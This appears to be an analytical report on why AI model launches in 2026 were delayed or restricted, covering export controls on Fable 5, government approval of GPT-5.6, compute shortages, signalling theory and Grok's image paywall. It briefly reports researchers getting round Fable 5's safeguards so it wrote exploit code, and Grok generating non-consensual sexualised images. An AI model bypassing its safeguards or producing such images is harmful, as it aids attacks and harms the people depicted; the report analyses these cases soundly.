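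Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic received a government directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June that barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the Commerce Department had invoked the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers emerging technologies important to national security. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country, so the rules could also apply to foreign users inside the US. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

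The government's directive did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The directive and the lack of a reliable nationality check together caused American customers to lose access.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* (2026) attributes it to Amazon researchers' discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified software flaws for them and once wrote code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws, and that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

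A person close to Anthropic told Dawn that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it. If that is right, officials changed their minds within three days, although they had learned of a new technique in the meantime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected a political motive, because the administration had feuded with Anthropic for almost a year over military use of Claude. The feud may have affected how harshly officials acted, but it can't be the whole explanation, since they soon restricted OpenAI too.

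The models returned in stages. Mythos 5 was available on a limited basis by 29 June, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Anthropic retrained a classifier to stop the technique, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that it blocked more than 99% of attempts, according to Techopedia. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to a set of security commitments. In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told the company that an export licence was "no longer required". Fable 5 returned the next day, with its subscription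 terms still unsettled.

More chips would not have shortened those weeks. A faster fix or a faster official review might have, because the government was waiting for Anthropic's engineers to finish the fix, and Anthropic then had to wait for the government's review.

### GPT-5.6, approved customer by customer

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. According to The Information, Altman told staff on 24 June that the company would start with a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

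The request to limit GPT-5.6's release came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Tom's Hardware reported that Lutnick also called Altman to warn him against releasing it publicly without approval from government agencies.

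The preview began on 26 June, through the API and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that there were about 20 partners, each individually approved by the government. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Altman's memo is probably the more reliable account, because he wrote it for staff who had to carry out the arrangement.

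OpenAI's announcement also gave other reasons for limiting access. The company wrote that its most capable version, Sol, had not reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework, but that tests could not cover every use, so it was pairing the model with stronger safeguards and "a phased release". It wanted to learn during the preview whether those safeguards interfered with legitimate work. It also planned to offer a very fast version of Sol, running on Cerebras chips, only to selected customers "as we expand capacity". A reader could therefore cite the same page as evidence that the government, safety concerns, product readiness or a chip shortage limited access.

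The government's request was the binding constraint on the main preview. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post in which Altman wrote that the preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* cites a Politico report to the same effect. OpenAI had an interest in blaming someone else for the wait, but a company that had planned to open the model to everyone must already have thought its safeguards good enough. Its safety reasons for the phased release could have been sincere without being the binding constraint.

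CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source confirmed that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, and late that night the company announced a public launch for 9 July. On that day OpenAI began giving Sol to paying ChatGPT users and a cheaper version, Terra, to free users of some of its tools. Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) reported that access might take 24 hours to reach everyone.

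OpenAI therefore went from about 20 partners to the general public in roughly a day. It could not have done so if it were badly short of chips, so it had spare capacity by 9 July at the latest. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports Altman's figure that Sol was 54% more token-efficient on coding tasks, which would also have reduced the load. OpenAI may have used the 13 days to prepare its servers, but Altman said it had been ready to open the model on 26 June.

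The reason the delay ended is less clear. Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* that Altman did not describe those changes. Faster engineering at OpenAI might have brought the launch forward if officials insisted on the changes, but only a faster government decision would have helped if OpenAI merely used the waiting time to make improvements.

### Was it a licence?

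A White House official denied that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted", the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The June order supports the official's account of the law.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare, nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but had not published it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner argues more fully that no single step created a licence, but that after 12 June every developer knew what might happen if it displeased the government. *The US now has a de facto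 model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) had reached the same conclusion while GPT-5.6's rollout was still on hold.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing, because it invokes no statute that allows it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But the Commerce Department did have a statute to rely on when it acted against Anthropic. The order's disclaimer limits only what the order itself authorises, so it leaves export law untouched. Lutnick's letter of 30 June refers to an actual licence. The US therefore had no general licensing rule for AI models, but officials could require a licence for a particular model overnight.

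Conner's case is weaker on what would happen to a company that refused a request, since OpenAI complied. The word "licence" may also make the arrangement sound more orderly than it was. A licence normally protects its holder, but Anthropic reportedly had the government's approval and still lost its market three days after launch. The administration's allies also disagreed about restricting releases. The White House had opposed wider access to Mythos Preview that spring, while Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks warned in June that such restrictions put America's lead at risk.

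The difference between a request and an order hardly matters for explaining a past delay, because a request that a company obeys can hold up a launch for as long as an order can. The difference matters more for predicting the next delay, because a company can refuse a request, and one with less to lose than OpenAI might do so.

### Live in one country, absent in another

The directive against Anthropic depended on nationality, which the company could not check. Most laws instead apply to a territory, and companies can usually block a feature by country. When a feature is missing from one region, local law is an obvious possible cause, but there are others.

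| Possible cause | Who goes without the feature | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Everyone under one legal system, including people whose language the feature already handles | A regulator's decision, a redesign, or a company's willingness to take the legal risk |
| Language support | Speakers of the missing languages, in any country | A version in those languages |
| Local capacity | Users whose requests must go to a full data centre in their region | New chips in that region |

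Apple's Live Translation is an unusually clear case. In September 2025 Apple began to let people wearing its AirPods earphones hear a foreign speaker's words in their own language. It withheld the feature from anyone who was in the European Union and had an Apple account registered there, so an American visiting Paris with a US account could still use it. The feature already handled French, German and Spanish, so language support was no obstacle in Paris or Berlin. The translation ran on the user's iPhone, so Apple did not need server capacity in Europe.

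MacRumors correctly guessed that the cause was legal, but it suspected the EU's privacy and AI laws. Later that month Apple instead named the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open some functions to rivals' products. Apple said it needed time to let other companies' devices use the feature without exposing people's conversations.

The Act did not forbid Live Translation, and Apple was calling for the Act's repeal that same month, so it had a reason to let Europeans notice the delay. Apple released the feature in the EU in December, with the law still in force. That is consistent with its claim that it had engineering work to finish, but Apple could also have delayed the feature to draw attention to the Act and released it once people had noticed.

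Meta's delay was harder to explain. In June 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's main privacy regulator in the EU, asked the company to postpone training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta agreed, and itself extended the delay to its assistant, Meta AI, saying it could not launch the product in Europe for the time being because it would be second-rate without local data.

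Language does not explain Meta AI's delay in the EU, since the assistant worked in French, German and Italian elsewhere from July 2024. A chip shortage is harder to rule out because the EU would have added many users, but Meta did not cite one and was launching the assistant in other countries at the time.

In March 2025 Meta launched a text-only version in the EU. It did not begin training the model on EU users' posts until May, so those posts cannot have been strictly necessary for a launch, although Meta may have decided that a weaker product was better than none. Privacy law probably caused much of the nine-month delay, but its effect depended partly on Meta's own judgement of what was worth launching and how much legal risk to accept.

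### The traces of an official decision

An official letter is the best evidence, particularly if it names the legal power, the product and the date. The letters about Fable 5 nearly settle why it disappeared. For GPT-5.6, outsiders had leaks, a company announcement and a White House denial, so they had to rely more on what the companies and officials did next.

If access changes around the day of a government or legal decision, especially for everyone at once, that is strong evidence that the decision caused the change. Fable 5 became unavailable within hours of the directive and returned a day after the controls ended, and GPT-5.6 opened to the public two days after its reported clearance. New chips, by contrast, usually let a company admit more users in steps. Meta's European launch did not show this timing, because a company that is unsure about the law may proceed without a ruling in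 its favour.

A restriction that follows a legal border also suggests that law is the cause. Live Translation was unavailable to accounts registered in the EU, which share a body of law but little else relevant to a translation feature. Outsiders can check a company's explanation if it names a jurisdiction and a statute, but a vague reference to "regulatory uncertainty" is much harder to check.

If reviews had a fixed length of 30 days, launches that repeatedly came 30 days after hand-over would suggest that the review determined their timing. Under the June order, though, 30 days is a maximum, and companies need not announce when they hand a model over. An observer who doesn't know the hand-over date can't distinguish a month of official review from a month spent waiting for chips.

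## How developers explain delays, and when to believe them

An outsider who doesn't know the dates of reviews, tests and chip deliveries usually has to start from the developer's explanation. The developer knows which requirement it met last, but it also cares what customers, investors and officials conclude. The credibility of its explanation depends mainly on how much the company would stand to lose by giving the same explanation if it were untrue.

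### Four kinds of explanation

| Explanation | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One reason | Altman on GPT-4.5, February 2025: "out of GPUs" | Why Plus subscribers had to wait and API customers did not |
| Several reasons, unranked | Altman on GPT-5, April 2025: "a bunch of reasons" | Which one set the date |
| A vague standard | Penn on Fable 5, June 2026: "more confident with our safety guardrails in place" | How good the guardrails had to be |
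| No reason | Apple on Siri, March 2025: "longer than we thought" | Whether the cause was quality, security, servers or something else |

An explanation that gives a single reason for a delay is the easiest to check, because readers can infer what should end the delay. Altman's explanation passed that check within about a week. A single reason can still leave out a choice the developer made, such as OpenAI's decision to keep its existing chips on other work.

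A developer can give several true reasons for a delay without revealing which one held up the release longest. In the invented video generator launch, a spokesperson could truthfully have blamed both chips and safety tests on 15 May, but only the tests on 1 June. Later updates are therefore worth comparing with the first one, since a reason that is no longer given was not the last to be resolved. Altman gave his reasons for GPT-5 four months before the launch, when all three could easily have been true.

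Penn's remark to Fortune (2026) has a different weakness, because Anthropic had published no standard that outsiders could check it against. OpenAI was even vaguer in 2024 when it said its new voice mode needed another month to reach "our bar", which could include safety, speed and reliability together. When OpenAI mentioned "different safeguards" for the GPT-5.5 API, it at least named the kind of work, though not how much was left.

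A developer's silence about the reason for a delay is hard to interpret. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if a seller can prove a fact with no downside but keeps quiet, buyers should assume the worst, because a seller with better news would have shared it. AI developers don't fit that model well, because a company would have to show rivals its supply contracts to prove that a chip order was late. A developer may also say nothing because it considers a gradual launch routine.

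### What each side gains

Citing safety as the reason for a delay makes a developer look responsible and can also advertise the product. After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way to signal "most powerful". Nolan (2026) thought the episode had left Anthropic in an enviable position, ahead on capability and attractive to the business and security customers it wanted.

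Talking about danger can also hurt a developer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its public positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, David Sacks has accused Anthropic's leaders of pursuing a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning rules that would hold back competitors. But this harm comes from the company's whole stance on AI policy. Once it has that reputation, blaming one more delay on safety adds little harm.

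When a developer blames a delay on limited capacity, it tells investors that demand exceeds supply, but it also tells customers that the service may be slow or unavailable. That is a serious admission for Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and that much of its revenue comes from customers who can cut back or leave with little or no notice. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* described the problem for investors, saying that without the capacity, "Anthropic cannot sell the intelligence".

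A shortage can reassure investors in another way, though. Kahn puts Anthropic's commitments to buy cloud computing at $475 billion or more, and the company owes much of that regardless of customer demand, so it would probably rather have investors worry that it has too few chips than too many.

Companies have reasons to attribute a rival's caution to a shortage of chips. Customers who believe the claim may expect the rival to be unreliable, and investors may conclude that the company making the claim was wise to spend heavily on data centres. OpenAI had both motives when it questioned Anthropic's computing supply in a 2026 memo to investors. People who own shares in chipmakers or data centres also benefit when others believe in a shortage.

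A coming share sale can affect developers differently. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* contrasted two companies preparing to sell shares. Anthropic, which was closer to publishing its prospectus, advertised that its new models' safeguards would interrupt 85% fewer medical and biology questions. OpenAI limited the release of its model Astra, and its head of strategic futures published an essay warning that more AI systems would escape human containment.

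A company may also slant its account differently for different audiences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company in its prospectus and played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, an admission of danger deserves more trust when the company makes it to investors than when it appears in a product announcement, and an admission of unreliability deserves more trust when the company makes it to customers.

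### How far words should move a listener

Bayes' rule gives the general answer. If the only candidates are safety and a chip shortage,

new odds of safety = old odds × P(statement if safety caused the delay) / P(statement if chips did)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that safety work caused a delay, and a 50% chance that a chip shortage did. Suppose also that developers blame safety 90% of the time when safety work caused the delay, and 60% of the time when a chip shortage did. The statement is then 1.5 times as likely if safety work was the cause, so it should raise the observer's estimate only to 60%. If developers short of chips blamed safety 10% of the time, the statement would be nine times as likely, and the estimate would rise to 90%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

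Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such statements can convey. In their standard example, a speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a listener tries to guess it. The speaker wants the guess to be too high by a fixed amount, b. In a gradual AI release, the number can stand for how dangerous a model is, and the speaker for a developer that gains from exaggerating the danger.

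With b = 0 the developer reports the exact number and listeners believe it. With b = 0.1 exact reports stop working. A developer whose model is at 0.5 would claim 0.6, listeners would learn to subtract 0.1, and the developer would then claim 0.7. At best, two messages survive:

| Message | True danger | Listeners' best guess |
|---|---|---|
| "Ordinary" | 0 to 0.3 | 0.15 |
| "Dangerous" | 0.3 to 1 | 0.65 |

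A developer at exactly 0.3 wants listeners to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so it has no preference between the two messages. Below 0.3 a developer does better with the first message, and above 0.3 with the second, so no developer gains by lying. In general, the number of credible messages is at most the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b < 1. When b is 0.25 or more, only one message is possible, so what the developer says conveys nothing.

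The model offers one explanation for vague official wording. A developer with a moderate bias can credibly say that an AI system is dangerous, but the word covers 70% of the scale, from a modest worry to a grave one. Listeners also have to know which way the developer is biased, and they may not if it wants to look both careful and in demand.

Actions can convey more than explanations. Michael Spence argued in 1973 that workers could prove their ability through education even if it taught them nothing, as long as it cost able workers less. In his example, employers pay 2 to workers they believe are able and 1 to the rest, and a year of schooling costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able one 1. If employers require a year and a half, able workers are better off studying, because they keep 1.25 after the cost of schooling. Less able workers would keep only 0.5, so they skip school and take the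 1. A burdensome action is therefore convincing only if someone faking it would lose more than they gained.

### When withholding a product costs little

Holding back a finished model can be this kind of signal because the developer gives up revenue, R. The developer also gains a reputation for caution, worth B, whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real, waiting also avoids expected harm, worth H, that the company would have cared about or paid for.

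A developer with a harmless model would put on a show of caution only if R is less than B. A developer with a dangerous one would wait as long as R is less than B + H. A delay is therefore convincing when

B < R < B + H

R depends on what else the chips could do. Suppose the withheld model would earn $100 an hour on each of 1,000 chips, B is $20 million and H is $200 million. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, a 30-day delay costs $72 million. That is too much to pay just to look cautious, so listeners can infer that the developer believes the model is dangerous. If each chip is already earning $90 an hour from older products, the delay costs only $7.2 million, and a developer with a harmless model would wait too.

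A safety claim is therefore weakest as evidence when computing capacity is short. The claim may still be true, but a developer without spare capacity would delay release whether or not its model was dangerous, so an outsider cannot infer from the delay that the model is dangerous.

A company partly decides whether its chips are "full". By Kahn's account, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Moving a tenth of the research money to serving customers would have increased spending on them by 40%. Some research machines may be poorly suited to serving customers, and the research may be worth more than the lost sales. Outsiders can't calculate R without knowing how much the company values its research.

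A developer can also use a withheld model internally, which lowers R further. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, but was not slowing its development broadly. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI. A company with such a plan may find a model very valuable even if no customer can use it.

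### Tests, reputation and broken pledges

Developers often publish evidence for their safety claims, contrary to the argument's premise that these claims are mere words. If a company reports that its model found serious flaws in widely used software, the software's makers can confirm the flaws. Evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute can repeat some of the tests where their access allows.

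Outside confirmation like this is good evidence that the developer did not invent the danger. It makes a large H more believable, and with it the claim that the developer would have waited even with idle chips. But the tests cannot show whether the chips were ready before the safeguards were, so they are poor evidence about which of the two delayed the release.

A developer caught in a lie would also lose trust, and criticism can come quickly. When Anthropic released Fable 5, Fortune reported that a restriction buried in the model's 319-page safety document had prompted a backlash from AI researchers within the week, and the company soon changed how the restriction worked. Those critics could read the document and try the model, but they would have had much more trouble catching a false account of a chip schedule.

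Concern for its reputation does not always hold a company to its promises, even when everyone can see what it does. Anthropic once promised to stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reports that the company dropped this pledge, and that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This suggests that developers become less willing to wait as competition increases the disadvantage of waiting, which is when a delay would be most informative to outsiders. Anthropic was open about the change, so it isn't evidence of dishonesty.

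### The first Claude

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a delay that might pass Spence's test. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said the company delayed the first Claude "roughly six months" because it was unsure of the model's safety properties and unsure that it wanted to "kick off a race". This was just before ChatGPT, so Anthropic arguably passed up the chance to launch the product that made chatbots famous. Amodei thought the choice had "real commercial consequences".

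If the account is right, R was very large in hindsight. But a signal depends on the cost the developer expected at the time, and in 2022 nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be. Anthropic was also a young company, and if it had too few chips to serve the public, an earlier launch would have earned it less.

The two reasons are not ranked, and the dates suggest that they did not matter equally throughout the delay. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic opened Claude to outside customers on 14 March 2023. If the six months ended with Claude's launch, they began in mid-September. Fear of starting a race could explain the first 11 weeks, but it poorly explains the 15 weeks after ChatGPT had started one, so the delay must have had another cause by then. Anthropic said in March that it had spent the past few months testing Claude with business partners such as Notion and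 Quora. That testing could have served safety, product quality or both.

Amodei also told the same audience that nobody truly knows what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people", which makes the safety reason harder to assess. Six months of private testing could therefore have reduced the uncertainty but not removed it. At some point Anthropic must have decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, but Amodei did not say what standard it used.

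Amodei was also not a neutral witness, because the interviewer had just said that a cynic would call the company's mission marketing and had asked for examples to the contrary. The story would be much stronger with records from 2022, such as test results, a dated decision to wait, or an estimate of how many users the company's chips could have served. Without them, the story makes it more likely that Anthropic was willing to give up revenue for caution, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic chose the March date for safety reasons. It is even weaker evidence about delays in 2026, when the company had far more customers and competitors.

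Amodei's other example is easier to check. Anthropic paid a team for years to study the inner workings of AI models and published the results, although the work had no commercial value at first. That spending suggests a real interest in safety, but it doesn't explain any particular delay.

### What developers have to disclose

Neither California's AI law, the EU's rules nor US securities law generally requires a developer to say why it limited access to a model.

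California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to regulating false explanations for delays. Developers that deploy a new frontier model must publish the model's release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require developers to explain their restrictions or the timing of a release.

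SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report violations. A company that invented a catastrophic danger to hide a chip shortage could break the law, but one that described a real danger accurately and kept quiet about its chips probably would not. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it usually wouldn't cover a false reason for delaying a voice-cloning feature.

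The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to keep technical documents for the European Commission's AI Office. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must also send the office a report on each such model, explaining why they considered it safe enough to release. They don't have to explain why they delayed a release. The Commission can ask for more information and fine a company that gives misleading answers. The public may see only a summary of the report.

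Securities law requires a company that wants to sell shares to the US public to file a registration statement describing its material risks and any known trends likely to affect its revenue. Investors can sue the company over a material falsehood in that statement without proving that it meant to deceive them.

Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October 2026 contains the warning about computing capacity that Forlini reported. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing, including the risk that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can find support in the filing for both the capacity explanation and the safety explanation. But lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of, because leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit and adding one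 does little harm. The spending figures are more informative because they show how the company divided its resources.

If a chip shortage had cost Anthropic a large share of its sales, the company would have to tell investors. A few weeks' wait on one subscription plan would probably not be material for a company that took in $16.28 billion in half a year. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also states on its cover that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. Its directors can therefore legally give up some revenue for safety, but they do not have to list the launches they delayed for that reason.

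## What outside observers can test

No law makes developers explain why a rollout is slow, so outsiders have to judge mainly from what developers do. Economists who study slow-growing countries have a similar problem. A country may lack savings, schools and good roads, and a list of its shortages doesn't show which one is holding back growth.

### How economists find a binding constraint

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, advised governments to look for the most binding constraint on growth instead of reforming whatever they could. They judge how tightly a constraint binds by its *shadow price*, which the encyclopedia entry *Shadow Prices* defines as the change in the best achievable result when the constraint changes slightly. A shadow price often equals the market price, but not always.

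From 17 June, the invented video generator's 4,000 chips served 400,000 people, so one more chip would have let in 100 more. If each paid $20 a month, the shadow price of a chip was $2,000 a month. In the launch week, though, the engineers admitted only 50,000 people in case they had missed faults. An extra chip would not have let in anyone else, so its shadow price for this launch was zero, although the developer would still have had to pay the market price for it.

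Outsiders can often see what people are willing to pay for a resource, even though they can't see its shadow price. Hausmann and colleagues compared Brazil and El Salvador, which both saved little, had poorly schooled workforces and grew slowly despite major reforms. Brazil paid real interest rates above 30% in 1998, and its growth rose and fell with the supply of foreign money. El Salvador paid some of the lowest rates in the region, and when its emigrants sent home much more money, domestic saving fell and investment did not rise. The economists concluded that a lack of savings was holding back Brazil, while El Salvador mainly lacked investments worth making.

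A developer can be short of chips overall without the shortage limiting a particular launch. The price Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX shows that it valued chips highly, but not which of its products the shortage was delaying.

*Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) summarises four signs of a binding constraint from *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008). The constraint has a high shadow price, easing it changes the outcome, people try to get around it, and those least dependent on it do best. The application of these signs to AI releases is original to this report.

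Some AI prices come close to revealing a shadow price. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI charged API customers 2.5 times the standard rate for priority processing and half the standard rate for jobs that could wait. Customers in a hurry therefore paid five times as much for the same tokens as those who could wait, which suggests that computing was worth much more at busy times. The price gap does not prove a shortage, because a developer with spare chips could also charge impatient customers more.

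How people try to get around a limit can also help show why it exists. Customers facing a chip shortage run jobs at night or open a second account. People blocked by a misuse safeguard reword their requests or hide who they are, and those blocked by a legal restriction in their country use software to appear to be in another. A chip shortage should also slow video more than text, while a misuse safeguard should let through a huge coding job if it is harmless.

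### Six tests

The table sets out what to expect from each cause if it alone is binding.

| What to look at | Chip shortage | Fear of misuse | Unfinished product | Government or law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When access widens | After new chips arrive or running costs fall | After new safeguards or test results | After engineers fix faults | After an official decision |
| What the developer restricts first | Flat-rate subscriptions | The API | The version with the faults | Whatever the order or law covers |
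| How it chooses users | By price or place in the queue | By identity and purpose | At random, or from volunteers | By official approval, nationality or location |
| Which requests fail | Heavy ones, especially at busy hours | Dangerous ones of any size | Ones the feature handles badly | Ones that local law forbids |
| Whether the same model already serves the public in another form | Probably not | Often | Sometimes | Often, in another country |
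| What rivals with more chips do | Offer the capability freely | Restrict it too | Offer it if theirs works | Restrict it if the same rules apply |

The date when access widens is the easiest of these to observe and perhaps the easiest to misread. Anthropic raised its limits on the day of the SpaceX deal, which is good evidence of a shortage because the company itself linked the two. A match in dates is weaker evidence if a developer gets new chips often. Anthropic's announcement of that deal listed four other large computing arrangements. If a developer announces new capacity every six weeks, and an observer counts any change in access within a week before or after an announcement as a match, a third of changes would match by chance.

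Capacity can also grow without any announcement. OpenAI reported that better software for dividing work among its chips had increased token generation speed by more than 20%. A developer could use such a gain to admit more people, and an observer watching only for chip deliveries would miss it.

The timing test fails for Fable 5, which returned on 1 July 2026, the day after the government lifted its export controls. Outsiders could be sure of this only because the official letters became public. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reported that the model came back with a new classifier and a 50% usage limit. Without the letters, the classifier would suggest that Anthropic had been waiting for a safeguard, and the usage limit would suggest that it was short of chips. Observers also have to test each change separately because, as Mehta pointed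 out, the restriction Anthropic planned for a week later was its own decision.

A developer short of chips is likely to restrict flat-rate subscribers before API customers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. One worried about misuse is more likely to hold back API access. OpenAI cited safeguards when it delayed GPT-5.5's API release by one day.

This test fails for GPT-5.2-Codex, because its much longer wait for the API was probably at least partly routine. Observers should therefore compare each launch with the developer's usual order of release, and give more weight to a change in that order than to the order itself.

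How a developer chooses its users seems to distinguish a shortage from a safety precaution more clearly. In September 2026, anyone who paid could use Fable 5.1, while Axios reported that Mythos 5.1 was available only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. But payment can also identify the person paying, as in the Grok case below.

Outsiders can run an experiment to find out which requests fail. They could write short and long requests on both harmless and sensitive subjects, then send each type many times at busy and quiet hours. If the long requests fail at busy hours whatever their subject, the likely cause is load. If the sensitive ones fail at any length and any hour, the developer is filtering content. The sensitive requests should be safe to answer, such as a question about how a famous old computer virus spread, because developers may suspend accounts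 that ask for real help with an attack. This test should detect GPT-5.5's classifiers for cybersecurity requests, which OpenAI warned "some users may find annoying initially".

A content filter is good evidence against a chip shortage, but it doesn't always mean the company fears public harm. Anthropic's classifier against distillation, for example, also protects its business.

Observers can also check whether the developer already serves the restricted model to the public in another form, as with Voice Engine and Mythos 5. This is evidence against a compute shortage only if the restricted form needs no more computing than the public one. A shortage can still limit a more demanding form. For example, OpenAI planned to limit the very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol to selected customers while it added capacity.

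Observers can make the same mistake with models that have similar names. GPT-5.5 Pro cost six times as much on the API as GPT-5.5. If the price reflects the computing involved, OpenAI's ability to serve GPT-5.5 to millions of people is weak evidence that it could have served them the Pro version.

Finally, an observer can check whether a rival with plenty of chips restricts the same capability. If it does, a shortage becomes a less likely explanation for every developer's restrictions. Axios' report on the June launch says that OpenAI, like Anthropic, let only vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners use its models for cybersecurity without restrictions. This comparison requires knowing which company has more chips to spare, which is harder to find out than which has more chips in total.

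This test also fails for GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited the preview at the government's request, so the overlap with the restrictions on Mythos 5 doesn't show a shared judgement about danger. A rival that releases a capability freely is also weak evidence, because it may just be less careful.

### Grok's paywall

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to people who address it in public posts on X, Musk's social network. In December 2025 xAI added image editing to Grok, and users soon asked it to put women in photographs into bikinis or transparent clothes. Nolan (2026) reported that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. On 9 January 2026 Grok's account posted, "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers."

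Someone who had missed the scandal would probably have called this rationing. Making an image takes more computing than writing a short text reply, free users pay nothing towards it, and the change cut off most of them at once. The word "currently" also suggests a temporary shortage. Access depended only on payment, regardless of what pictures people wanted to make.

The circumstances suggest that X limited Grok's image generation to paying users for some reason other than a chip shortage. RNZ's *Musk's AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026) connects the change with the backlash, and *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users* (Figueiredo, 2026) notes that regulators around the world were pressing the company. According to TechSpot, non-paying users could still make images in the separate Grok app. Restricting image generation only on X would have done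 little to relieve a chip shortage, unless X and the app ran on separate chips.

Charging for a feature can work as an identity check. Figueiredo points out that only users who had given full account and payment details could now use the feature, and DW says the paywall was meant to prevent anonymous users from abusing the tool. Presumably people would behave better if X could identify them.

But the free app also weakens the claim that xAI was trying to prevent harm, since anyone who wanted such a picture could still make one there. The main change was that fewer of these images appeared in public on X, because the app did not publish what people made. TechSpot thought X wanted a quick way to get the images out of its feed. That would have spared some victims public humiliation, but X may just as well have been protecting itself from regulators as protecting the people in the photographs.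 Money may have mattered too, since a company that only wanted to know who its users were could have admitted free users who proved their identity.

The measures X announced on 14 January look much more like a safeguard. DW quotes X's safety team as saying that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including paying subscribers. X also blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where that was illegal. Because this second block depended on local law, an observer would have to repeat the experiment with blocked requests in several countries to understand it.

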